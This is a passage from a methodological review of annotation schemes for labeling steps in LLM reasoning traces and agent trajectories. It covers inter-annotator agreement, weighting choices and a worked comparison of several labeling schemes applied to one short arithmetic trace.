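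| Between the model and the human majority | 90.9% | 0.868 |

The last figure is much higher partly because a majority vote discards the label of anyone who disagrees with the other two people. Suppose two people label a segment Reasoning, the third labels it Planning, and the model labels it Reasoning. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees (33%), but the model's label matches two of the three people's labels (67%) and the majority label (100%). The comparison also leaves out five segments with no majority label, which were probably among the hardest.

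The kappa of 0.868 is good evidence that GPT-5.6-sol usually picks the most popular human label when there is one. It doesn't show that the definitions are clear, and the 0.470 suggests they aren't. The model matched the majority on 50 of 55 segments, but with so few segments the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 96%. Zhou and colleagues also used these segments to calibrate their annotation instructions, so a new sample would be a better test.

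For the other 60 segments, people could see a machine suggestion and either accept it or choose another label. The model matched the majority label on only 73.2% of the 56 segments that had one, even though one would expect the suggestions to raise agreement, as seems to have happened when Lee and colleagues edited a model's labels. Its average agreement with individual people was 67.2%, about the same as their agreement with each other (67.7%). The earlier 90.9% and this 73.2% come from different segments, so comparing them can't show what effect the suggestions had, but the gap is a good reason not to rely too much on either figure.

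The team also had two annotators mark which of 17 kinds of error occurred in each of 42 trajectories. They agreed on 86.8% of these yes-or-no decisions, but their kappa was 0.472, almost the same as for the functional labels. Most errors were absent from most trajectories, so the annotators could easily agree by chance.

### Pooled and equal weighting

Agents' trajectories vary greatly in length, which makes it important how researchers calculate the share of a label. If trajectory *i* has *n*ᵢ segments and *v*ᵢ of them are Verification, there are two obvious ways to combine *N* trajectories:

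pooled share = (v₁ + … + v_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N)

equal-weight share = (v₁/n₁ + … + v_N/n_N) / N

The pooled share is the fraction of all segments in the collection that are labeled Verification. The equal-weight share is the average of the Verification fractions for each trajectory, with long and short trajectories counting equally.

Pooling segments across trajectories and weighting each trajectory equally can lead to opposite conclusions. When Kimi-K2.6 used the harness ZeroClaw and gave wrong answers to questions from HLE-Verifiable, a set of expert-level problems, Verification made up 26.7% of the pooled segments but 3.4% with equal weighting. One trajectory had got stuck checking and contained 211 of the 217 Verification segments, so the pooled figure alone could wrongly suggest that the agent tends to check a lot when it fails.

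Tool Use had the same problem. For Gemma with ZeroClaw on the same questions, Tool Use made up 61.0% of the segments in wrong attempts, but all of those Tool Use segments came from one trajectory out of 75. Weighting each trajectory equally reduced the share to 1.3%.

Weighting trajectories equally is usually better for describing what an agent typically does, but it makes one check in a two-step trajectory count as much as 50 in a 100-step trajectory. The pooled share is more useful for questions about total cost. Reporting both makes it easy to see when a few long trajectories dominate the pooled share.

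Combining results from different models can also mislead. Among wrong answers on HLE-Verifiable, the model annotator found repetitive cycles in 36.8% of attempts with the harness OpenCode and 39.4% with ZeroClaw, a gap of less than 3 percentage points. But within each of the three models, OpenCode's rate was 8 to 14 points lower. The combined gap is smaller because Qwen3.5-27B, which repeated itself most, supplied 100 of OpenCode's 253 attempts but only 47 of ZeroClaw's 218.

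### Ten labels and several quotes per step

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, labeled far more data to find out whether models have stable habits across tasks. They collected 345,667 published trajectories and selected 27,803 of them, from 80 models and 50 harnesses, for labeling. Each step is everything the model produces in one call, including its reasoning, its message to the user and its tool calls. GPT-OSS-120B chose up to three short quotes from each of the 947,383 steps and labeled every quote.

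The ten labels come from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which sorts agents' behavior into 10 actions and 46 narrower sub-actions. To check the model's labels, Zhao and colleagues had one person annotate 56 steps from eight trajectories. The table shows how many steps the model and the person each assigned to each label, and the kappa between them.

| Label | What it covers | Person | Model | Kappa |
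|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Exchanging information with users, tools or the environment | 16 | 23 | 0.11 |
| Retrieval | Getting information from files, databases or the web | 11 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning | Working with information already in context | 8 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Planning | Working out what to do next | 11 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Evaluating | Judging quality or correctness | 7 | 9 | −0.16 |
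| Deciding | Committing to an option | 4 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Executing | Carrying out an action | 41 | 34 | 0.25 |
| Reflecting | Examining its own earlier work | 6 | 2 | −0.06 |
| Learning | Updating knowledge that lasts beyond the task | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Memory | Storing, updating or discarding notes | 13 | 0 | 0.00 |

The overall kappa was 0.30. Agreement was especially poor for Evaluating, with a kappa of −0.16. With these counts, that value means the person and the model never gave that label to the same step.

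The label set is one likely cause, because its labels overlap. An agent that opens a file interacts with its environment (Grounding), obtains information (Retrieval) and carries out a command (Executing). Gao and colleagues built the labels from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers, and two of them then agreed well on 20 new descriptions (kappa 0.87 for the ten actions). But the researchers who wrote those descriptions had already named the behavior, whereas someone labeling a trajectory has to infer it from the raw text of each step. Agreement on the descriptions is therefore weak evidence of agreement on trajectories.

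Allowing several quotes per step probably lowered agreement further. Suppose a step contains a plan, an inference, a command and a check. If the person quotes the first three and the model quotes the last three, they disagree about Planning and Evaluating even if they would have agreed on every quote's label. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the segments in advance. Having the person label the quotes the model picked would have separated disagreement about labels from disagreement about what to quote.

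The sample is also too small to say much about the rarer labels. The counts for Deciding imply that the two annotators agreed on one step, and agreeing on one more would have raised kappa from 0.24 to 0.54. Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement over Planning and Reasoning, which the model applied at least twice as often as the person did, or over Memory, which the model never applied. Because only one person labeled the steps, we can't know whether another would have agreed with the model.

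This matters for the study's main results because, of the six traits Zhao and colleagues found, the two based on functional labels depend heavily on Planning and Reasoning. One of these, which they called "planful", correlated with task success (r = 0.38). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 scored highest on it, and GPT-5.1 and o3 were among the lowest. The underlying measurements were very stable, with split-half reliabilities of about 0.95, but this doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model annotator that consistently mistook something else for planning would also produce stable measurements.

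Hidden reasoning may also affect the scores. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on the trait, and OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning, so the annotator could not see plans made there. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning of recent Claude models is also hidden. It is safer to read the result as a measure of how often models state their next step than of how much they plan.

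Gao and colleagues give a more modest example of how such labels can be useful. In one failed attempt to fix a bug, an agent wrote that it should test its change, noted that it couldn't run a server, and submitted the change anyway. The labels made this sequence easy to spot. In 32 other trajectories, it occurred in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes, a difference that could easily be chance. The sequence is still useful for developers to look for.

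### When two models agree

Annotators have to divide a trajectory into steps before they can label it, and different platforms record runs in different formats. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts six of these formats into a nested list of steps. If one agent gives a subtask to another, the second agent's steps appear beneath the first's. When a step contains smaller steps, the tool leaves the larger one unselected so that annotators don't label the same text twice. On 40 runs, the tool reproduced all 235 units from an earlier hand-built project, which is good evidence that it handles that project's format correctly.

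Annotrace users write their own questions about the steps, or have a model read ten runs and suggest some, instead of using a built-in set of labels. People and models then answer the same questions. In a test on six runs, two models gave the same answer 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

That result measures agreement between two models, which could both make the same mistake, so it doesn't establish that the answers were right. It also rests on only 22 answers, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73. We can't learn much from it about functional labels either, because the paper's example question is whether a step was correct. In one of the paper's example runs, a worker agent checking whether someone is an actor writes "software engineer" in its reasoning but answers "yes". Two annotators could agree that this step is a check and still miss the error.

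*TraceML* (2026) reports more informative comparisons. It labels the intent behind steps in machine-learning development, using six categories. The main model annotator was consistent with itself (kappa 0.834) but agreed less with a second model (0.611, or 0.724 without unreadable outputs). A human audit of 100 steps, some by people and some by agents, gave a kappa of 0.68, and agreement was no lower for the agents' steps. This check matters when a study compares people with agents, because a difference in labels could otherwise come from the annotator.

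### Labels for coding traces

Many agents write software, but most studies of functional labels in coding use traces without tools, in which the model can only predict what its code would do. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, read 1,150 traces from five models and found 15 actions, ranging from identifying constraints to checking style. Some are distinguished by timing, so weighing two approaches is "solution comparison" before the model has written code and "alternative exploration" afterward.

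Each trace could have several labels, and the researchers recorded only whether each action was present. Two people's labels agreed with a kappa of 0.705. Writing unit tests was the action most associated with correct code, though the correlation was weak. The models never ran these tests, so the correlation arose either because thinking through the cases helped or because the models wrote tests more often on easier tasks.

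In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) labeled segments instead, using six categories: sensemaking, diagnosis, strategy, verification, revision and closure. Their study suggests that small validation samples can overstate agreement. Three annotators first labeled 92 segments and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.790. After they refined their rules, two of them labeled 3,943 segments from 104 new traces, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.57. The two statistics aren't identical, but the difference in trace length may matter more. The first sample came from eight short traces with about 12 segments each, while the later traces averaged 38. Zhou and colleagues' sample of 60 segments could also have overstated agreement.

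The final labels differed sharply between tasks. Verification made up 34.3% of segments when models wrote new code but only 4.8% when they fixed bugs, where diagnosis was the largest category (46.1%). *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, however, found verification to be prominent in debugging, with models checking the fault, changing the code and checking again. The studies used different models and bugs, but their definitions probably explain much of the contrast, so the 4.8% figure doesn't necessarily mean that models rarely check their repairs. The first scheme has a separate label for finding the cause of a failure, while the second has a broad label for "testing, debugging, and validating".

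*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* also offers some evidence of transfer in the third sense, where a classifier works on new models without retraining. The classifier used the frequency, order and position of eight labels, along with measures of length, to identify which of four coding tasks a trace came from. After training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it was right 86.1% of the time on other traces from that model, 83.4% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 84.5% on GLM-5.1's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

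This is a good result, but the classifier predicts a task from labels, which is easier than predicting the labels from text. The scheme has no label for calculation, so when a model works out what a program will print, tracing the values line by line seems to count mostly as verification. That makes the task easy to recognize, but it also means that "verification" in those traces often refers to the main work of solving the problem.

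## One trace labeled under each scheme

In the coding study at the end of the last section, "verification" often meant tracing a program's values line by line, which other schemes would call calculation. The table labels the short bit-counting trace under each scheme to show how often such differences arise. The labels are the author's own, based on each scheme's published definitions. Nobody else has checked them, and another annotator could reasonably change several. A dash means no label fits.

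| Sentence | Four behaviors | Eight functions | ThinkARM episodes | Pólya-based operations | ReasoningFlow | AlphaDiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We need the number of bits in 66666 base 16. | – | Problem setup | Read | Extraction | Restatement | Understanding |
| 2. Each base-16 digit is four bits. | – | Fact retrieval | Analyze | Recall | Fact | Reasoning |
| 3. So I'll multiply the number of digits by four. | – | Plan generation | Plan | – | Planning | Planning |
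| 4. 5 × 4 = 20. | – | Active computation | Implement | Arithmetic computation | Conclusion | Reasoning |
| 5. Wait, the leading digit may not need all four bits. | Backtracking | Uncertainty management | Explore | – | Reflection | Verification |
| 6. 6 in binary is 110, which has three bits. | – | Fact retrieval | Implement | Recall | Fact, then Reasoning | Reasoning |
| 7. So the total is 3 + 16 = 19. | – | Active computation | Implement | Arithmetic computation | Conclusion | Verification |
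| 8. Check: the number is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19. | Verification | Self-checking | Verify | Arithmetic computation | Planning, then Reasoning | Verification |
| 9. The answer is 19. | – | Final answer emission | Answer | Final answer | Conclusion | Finalization |

Gandhi and colleagues count behaviors over a whole trace, so the column for the four behaviors marks only where each occurrence begins. Sentence 3 isn't subgoal setting because it gives a plan for the whole answer rather than an intermediate target.

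ReasoningFlow splits sentences 6 and 8, making eleven segments. An "attack" link runs from sentence 4 to sentence 7, which corrects it, and a "verify" link runs from sentence 7 to the word "Check:". Sentences 4 and 7 are Conclusions because Lee and colleagues use that label for a calculation that produces the quantity the question asks for. The ThinkARM guidebook instead uses the label Implement for a conclusion that follows from a calculation.

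### Four hard sentences

Sentence 5 could be labeled as doubt, monitoring, a check or the start of a backtrack. In ThinkARM it can't be Monitor, because Li and colleagues reserve that label for remarks without specific content, such as "Wait" alone. Their guidebook lists "Wait, but maybe..." as a sign of Explore, which fits sentence 5. But it also lists "But this seems to contradict..." as a sign of Verify, and an annotator who read sentence 5 as questioning the answer 20 could choose that label.

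Model annotators disagree about similar cases. In ThinkARM's hand-labeled data, people labeled 445 sentences as Monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 133 of these as Verify, while GPT-4.1 did so for only 6.

Under ReasoningFlow's test, such a sentence is probably Reflection if the solution still works without it. Sentence 5 meets this test because sentences 6 and 7 lead to 19 without it. The guide also says that "Wait" followed by a fact is not Reflection, but this doesn't rule out sentence 5, which only raises a possibility.

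Sentence 6 is hard to label because the model could be recalling that 6 is 110 in binary or working it out. The text shows no working, so fact retrieval and recall seem the better choices in schemes that have them. ThinkARM's nearest label for recall is Analyze, which covers theory and inference without concrete calculation. But its guidebook puts "Let's denote" under Analyze and "Let's denote x=10" under Implement, so a specific number seems to favor Implement.

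The probe that Jeong and colleagues trained on activations doesn't resolve this. They compared each segment with one that had similar words but a different label, and with one that had the same label but different words. For all eight operations, the probe's scores typically followed the label more than the words. But the confidence intervals for recall and arithmetic computation included zero, so the evidence for these two labels is weak.

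Sentence 7 could be result consolidation under the eight functions because it adds two partial results. Active computation fits slightly better because the sentence also computes the 16 bits for the other four digits, which appear nowhere earlier. The two labels are close enough that the probe in *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, classified 16% of result consolidation sentences as active computation. Under AlphaDiana's scheme, sentence 7 is Verification instead, because Zhou and colleagues define that label as checking or revising an existing result, and the sentence revises 20 to 19.

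Sentence 8 checks the answer by calculating. Bogdan and colleagues' example of self-checking has the same form, with "Let me verify" and a calculation in one sentence, and so does an example of Verify in the ThinkARM guidebook. If the model had written "Let me check." as a separate sentence, Bogdan and colleagues' scheme would probably label the calculation after it active computation, and ThinkARM would probably label it Implement. AlphaDiana would still label it Verification because it checks an existing result.

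Jeong and colleagues told their human annotators to judge a segment by its main function rather than its wording, which favors calling sentence 8 a check. But none of their eight main operations covers checking. The annotators could also choose "None of the above", which would be reasonable here.

### The share of verification

The next table counts the segments labeled as verification, first as above and then under another defensible reading.

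| Scheme | As labeled above | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Four behaviors | 1 of 9 (11%) | 3 of 9 (33%) if a check lasts until the model knows whether 20 is right |
| Eight functions | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2 of 9 (22%) if sentence 5 also gets a self-checking tag |
| ThinkARM | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2 of 9 (22%) if sentence 5 is Verify |
| Pólya-based operations | 0 of 9 (0%) | 2 of 9 (22%) with the full set of 28 labels |
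| ReasoningFlow | 0 of 11 (0%) | 2 of 11 (18%) if both parts of sentence 8 count because of the "verify" link |
| AlphaDiana | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 of 1 (0%) if the trace is a single paragraph |

The second reading of the four behaviors uses the rule that Pardinas and colleagues added, under which verification ends only when the model has determined whether a result holds. Under this rule, sentences 5 and 6 are part of verification, and sentence 7 is the backtrack. Of the 28 Pólya-based labels, strategy validation is the closest match for sentences 5 and 8, though its definition concerns whether a method or assumption was valid.

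AlphaDiana's result depends on the layout of the text. Each paragraph or list item is a segment, so the numbered trace has nine segments. If the model had written the same words as one paragraph, the trace would be a single segment with several functions. Zhou and colleagues rank finalization first, so the whole trace would get that label and the check would not be counted.

The shares also depend on the unit counted. Li and colleagues report shares of tokens. If we count words as a rough substitute, treating each separate number or symbol as a word, sentence 8 makes up 11 of the 73 words, so the share of the trace that ThinkARM labels as verification rises from 11% to 15%.

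The choice of annotator can make a difference of similar size. On the hand-labeled ThinkARM sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 18.1% as verification, compared with 14.7% for human annotators, while GPT-4.1 labeled fewer than the humans did.

### Translating labels between schemes

This table matches the schemes' labels by function. "One to one" means most schemes have a label used mainly for that function. "Split" means some schemes divide the function between labels, and "merged" means some combine it with other functions.

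| Function | Match | Four behaviors | Eight functions | ThinkARM | Pólya-based operations | ReasoningFlow | AlphaDiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the final answer | One to one | – | Final answer emission | Answer | Final answer | Conclusion | Finalization |
| Restating the question | Nearly one to one | – | Problem setup | Read | Extraction | Restatement | Understanding |
| Announcing a step | Split | Subgoal setting | Plan generation | Plan or Explore | Decomposition | Planning | Planning |
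| Recalling knowledge | Merged | – | Fact retrieval | Analyze | Recall | Fact | Reasoning |
| Calculating | Split and merged | – | Active computation | Implement | Arithmetic computation or algebraic manipulation | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Expressing doubt | Split and merged | – | Uncertainty management | Monitor or Explore | – | Reflection | Verification, if about a result |
| Checking a result | One to one in four schemes | Verification | Self-checking | Verify | – | "Verify" link | Verification |
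| Abandoning an approach | Merged or missing | Backtracking | Uncertainty management | – | – | "Backtrack" link | – |
| Working back from the goal | No counterpart | Backward chaining | – | – | – | – | – |
| Calling a tool | No counterpart | – | – | – | – | – | Tool Use |

The labels match most closely at the beginning and end of a trace. Even there, their boundaries differ because Conclusion and Answer both include provisional answers, and Restatement includes repetition of the model's own earlier text. ReasoningFlow's Assumption has no close counterpart in the other columns, although the full Pólya-based set has a label for forming hypotheses.

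Converting detailed labels into broad ones is easier than the reverse. Recall, deduction and arithmetic computation would usually all become Reasoning in AlphaDiana. A segment labeled Reasoning could be any of the three, so someone would have to relabel the text to tell them apart.

Even a sensible conversion between schemes can fail on Verification, the label that matters most. Suppose a researcher converts ThinkARM's labels for the bit-counting trace into AlphaDiana's, turning Analyze and Implement into Reasoning, Explore into Planning, and the others into their closest matches. Seven of the nine labels are correct, but sentences 5 and 7, both Verification under AlphaDiana, are mislabeled, so the researcher finds only one of the three verification segments.

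### Comparing the agreement figures

The table sets out published figures for how well annotators agree. The last column shows whether the annotators received the segments in advance.

| Scheme | Labels | Segment | Annotators | Sample | Agreement | Segments given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's levels (Zoumpoulidi and colleagues) | 6 | Variable, from a clause to several sentences | Two people | 1,633 segments | Cohen's kappa 0.893 | Yes |
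| ReasoningFlow (Lee and colleagues) | 8 | Sentence or part of one | Two of four authors per trace | 1,657 segments | Alpha 0.885 | Yes |
| Pólya-based operations (Jeong and colleagues) | 8 | Variable | Three of seven people per segment | 84 segments | Fleiss' kappa 0.666 | Yes |
| AlphaDiana (Zhou and colleagues) | 6 | Paragraph, list item or tool call | Pairs among three people | 60 segments | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.470 | Yes |
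| AlphaDiana | 6 | Same | GPT-5.6-sol and one person | 60 segments | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.644 | Yes |
| AlphaDiana | 6 | Same | GPT-5.6-sol and the human majority | 55 segments | Cohen's kappa 0.868 | Yes |
| Pólya-based operations | 8 | Variable | GPT-5 and the human majority | 84 segments | Cohen's kappa 0.715 | Yes |
| ThinkARM (Li and colleagues) | 8 | Sentence | GPT-5 and human labels | 7,067 sentences | Cohen's kappa 0.83 | Yes |
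| ReasoningFlow | 8 | Sentence or part of one | Gemini 3 Flash and human labels | 31 traces | Alpha 0.820 | Yes |
| Agent actions (Zhao and colleagues) | 10 | Up to three quotes per step | GPT-OSS-120B and one person | 56 steps | Cohen's kappa 0.30 | Steps only |

The AlphaDiana rows at 0.470 and 0.644 are the fairest to compare because they use the same segments and the same statistic. The 0.868 isn't directly comparable because it is based on a majority vote.

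The human agreement figures for the Pólya-based operations and AlphaDiana can be compared after some adjustment. Both samples were small, and as far as the papers report, neither group of annotators consisted only of people who had helped design the scheme. Jeong and colleagues' annotators were unanimous on 50 segments and split two to one on 31, so pairs of annotators agreed about 72% of the time, compared with 63% in Zhou and colleagues' study. That gap is smaller than the gap between the kappas.

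Part of the difference comes from chance agreement. Jeong and colleagues sampled up to 12 segments for each label, which kept the labels fairly balanced. Calculated from the kappas, chance agreement was about 16% in their sample and 31% in Zhou and colleagues'. If it had been 16% in both, AlphaDiana's kappa would have been about 0.56, roughly halving the gap. The remaining difference could come from the definitions, the segments or the small samples.

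The figures for agreement with a human majority also need adjusting, because the two papers treat segments without a majority differently. Jeong and colleagues counted three such segments as errors by GPT-5, which gave 76.2% raw agreement. Zhou and colleagues excluded five, which gave 90.9%. Counting those five as errors would lower their figure to 83.3% and reduce the gap between the papers from 14.7 to 7.1 percentage points.

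The high values for Bloom's levels and ReasoningFlow come from larger samples, but the annotators included authors, so these values don't show that ReasoningFlow's definitions are clearer than AlphaDiana's.

In ReasoningFlow, the model's 0.820 can be compared with the human figure of 0.885 because both describe the same labels on hand-labeled traces. ThinkARM's 0.83 has no comparable human figure.

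There is no comparable row for the four behaviors or the eight functions. Kim and colleagues measured agreement on counts of the four behaviors in whole traces, and annotators can agree on a count even when they have different sentences in mind. In their overview of schemes, Lee and colleagues credit *Thought Anchors* with a check by several human annotators, but Bogdan and colleagues report no agreement figure in that paper.

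Only the last row measures agreement on which text to label. It has the lowest value, though overlapping labels probably also lowered it. The other rows leave out this source of disagreement, which affects any real project. In the bit-counting trace, the choice of whether to split sentences 6 and 8 changes the number of segments by more than a fifth.

### Two schemes on the same traces

The best way to test the translation table would be to label many sentences under both schemes and cross-tabulate the results. If people labeled 200 sentences Verify in ThinkARM, the cross-tabulation would show how many were self-checking and how many were active computation under the eight functions. Having the same people use both schemes would also help, because differences between annotators could otherwise be mistaken for differences between schemes.

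Several studies have come close to labeling one trace under each scheme. Chen and colleagues labeled the same traces with the four behaviors and with the categories that LOT proposed, but they compared how well each set could be used to identify the model that wrote a trace. Tam and colleagues applied the four behaviors to the same traces in two ways, and one way found much less backtracking than the other, which shows that the same label names can give very different results.

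Lee and colleagues used the causal scores from *Thought Anchors* in their comparison, not its eight functions, so the comparison doesn't show whether Planning and plan generation cover the same sentences.

### Trained labelers on new data

Jeong and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B worked on two new sets of problems without retraining, and a second measure they report, the area under the precision-recall curve, supports this. This measure uses the same two shares as F1 and is stricter than the area under the ROC curve for uncommon labels, because many false alarms lower it sharply. It was 0.742 on the original problems, 0.764 on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and 0.799 on MATH-500's mathematics problems. Within this one model, the probe therefore lost no measurable accuracy, although different proportions of labels in the new sets could have raised the scores.

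On traces with wrong answers, the probe also scored lower by the stricter measure on deduction segments that contained a factual error (0.768) than on those that didn't (0.847). Recall showed no such loss (0.957 with errors and 0.943 without). A mistaken inference may look less like a typical deduction, while a misremembered formula still looks like recall. A trained labeler could therefore be less accurate in the passages that matter most for studying failures.

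The classifier in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* also worked on new models, but it started from finished labels. A direct test for text labelers would be to train one on sentences from mathematics traces, then compare its labels with human labels on legal or medical traces. The bit-counting trace suggests which errors to look for, since a labeler that has learned to associate numbers with calculation could easily miss the check in sentence 8.
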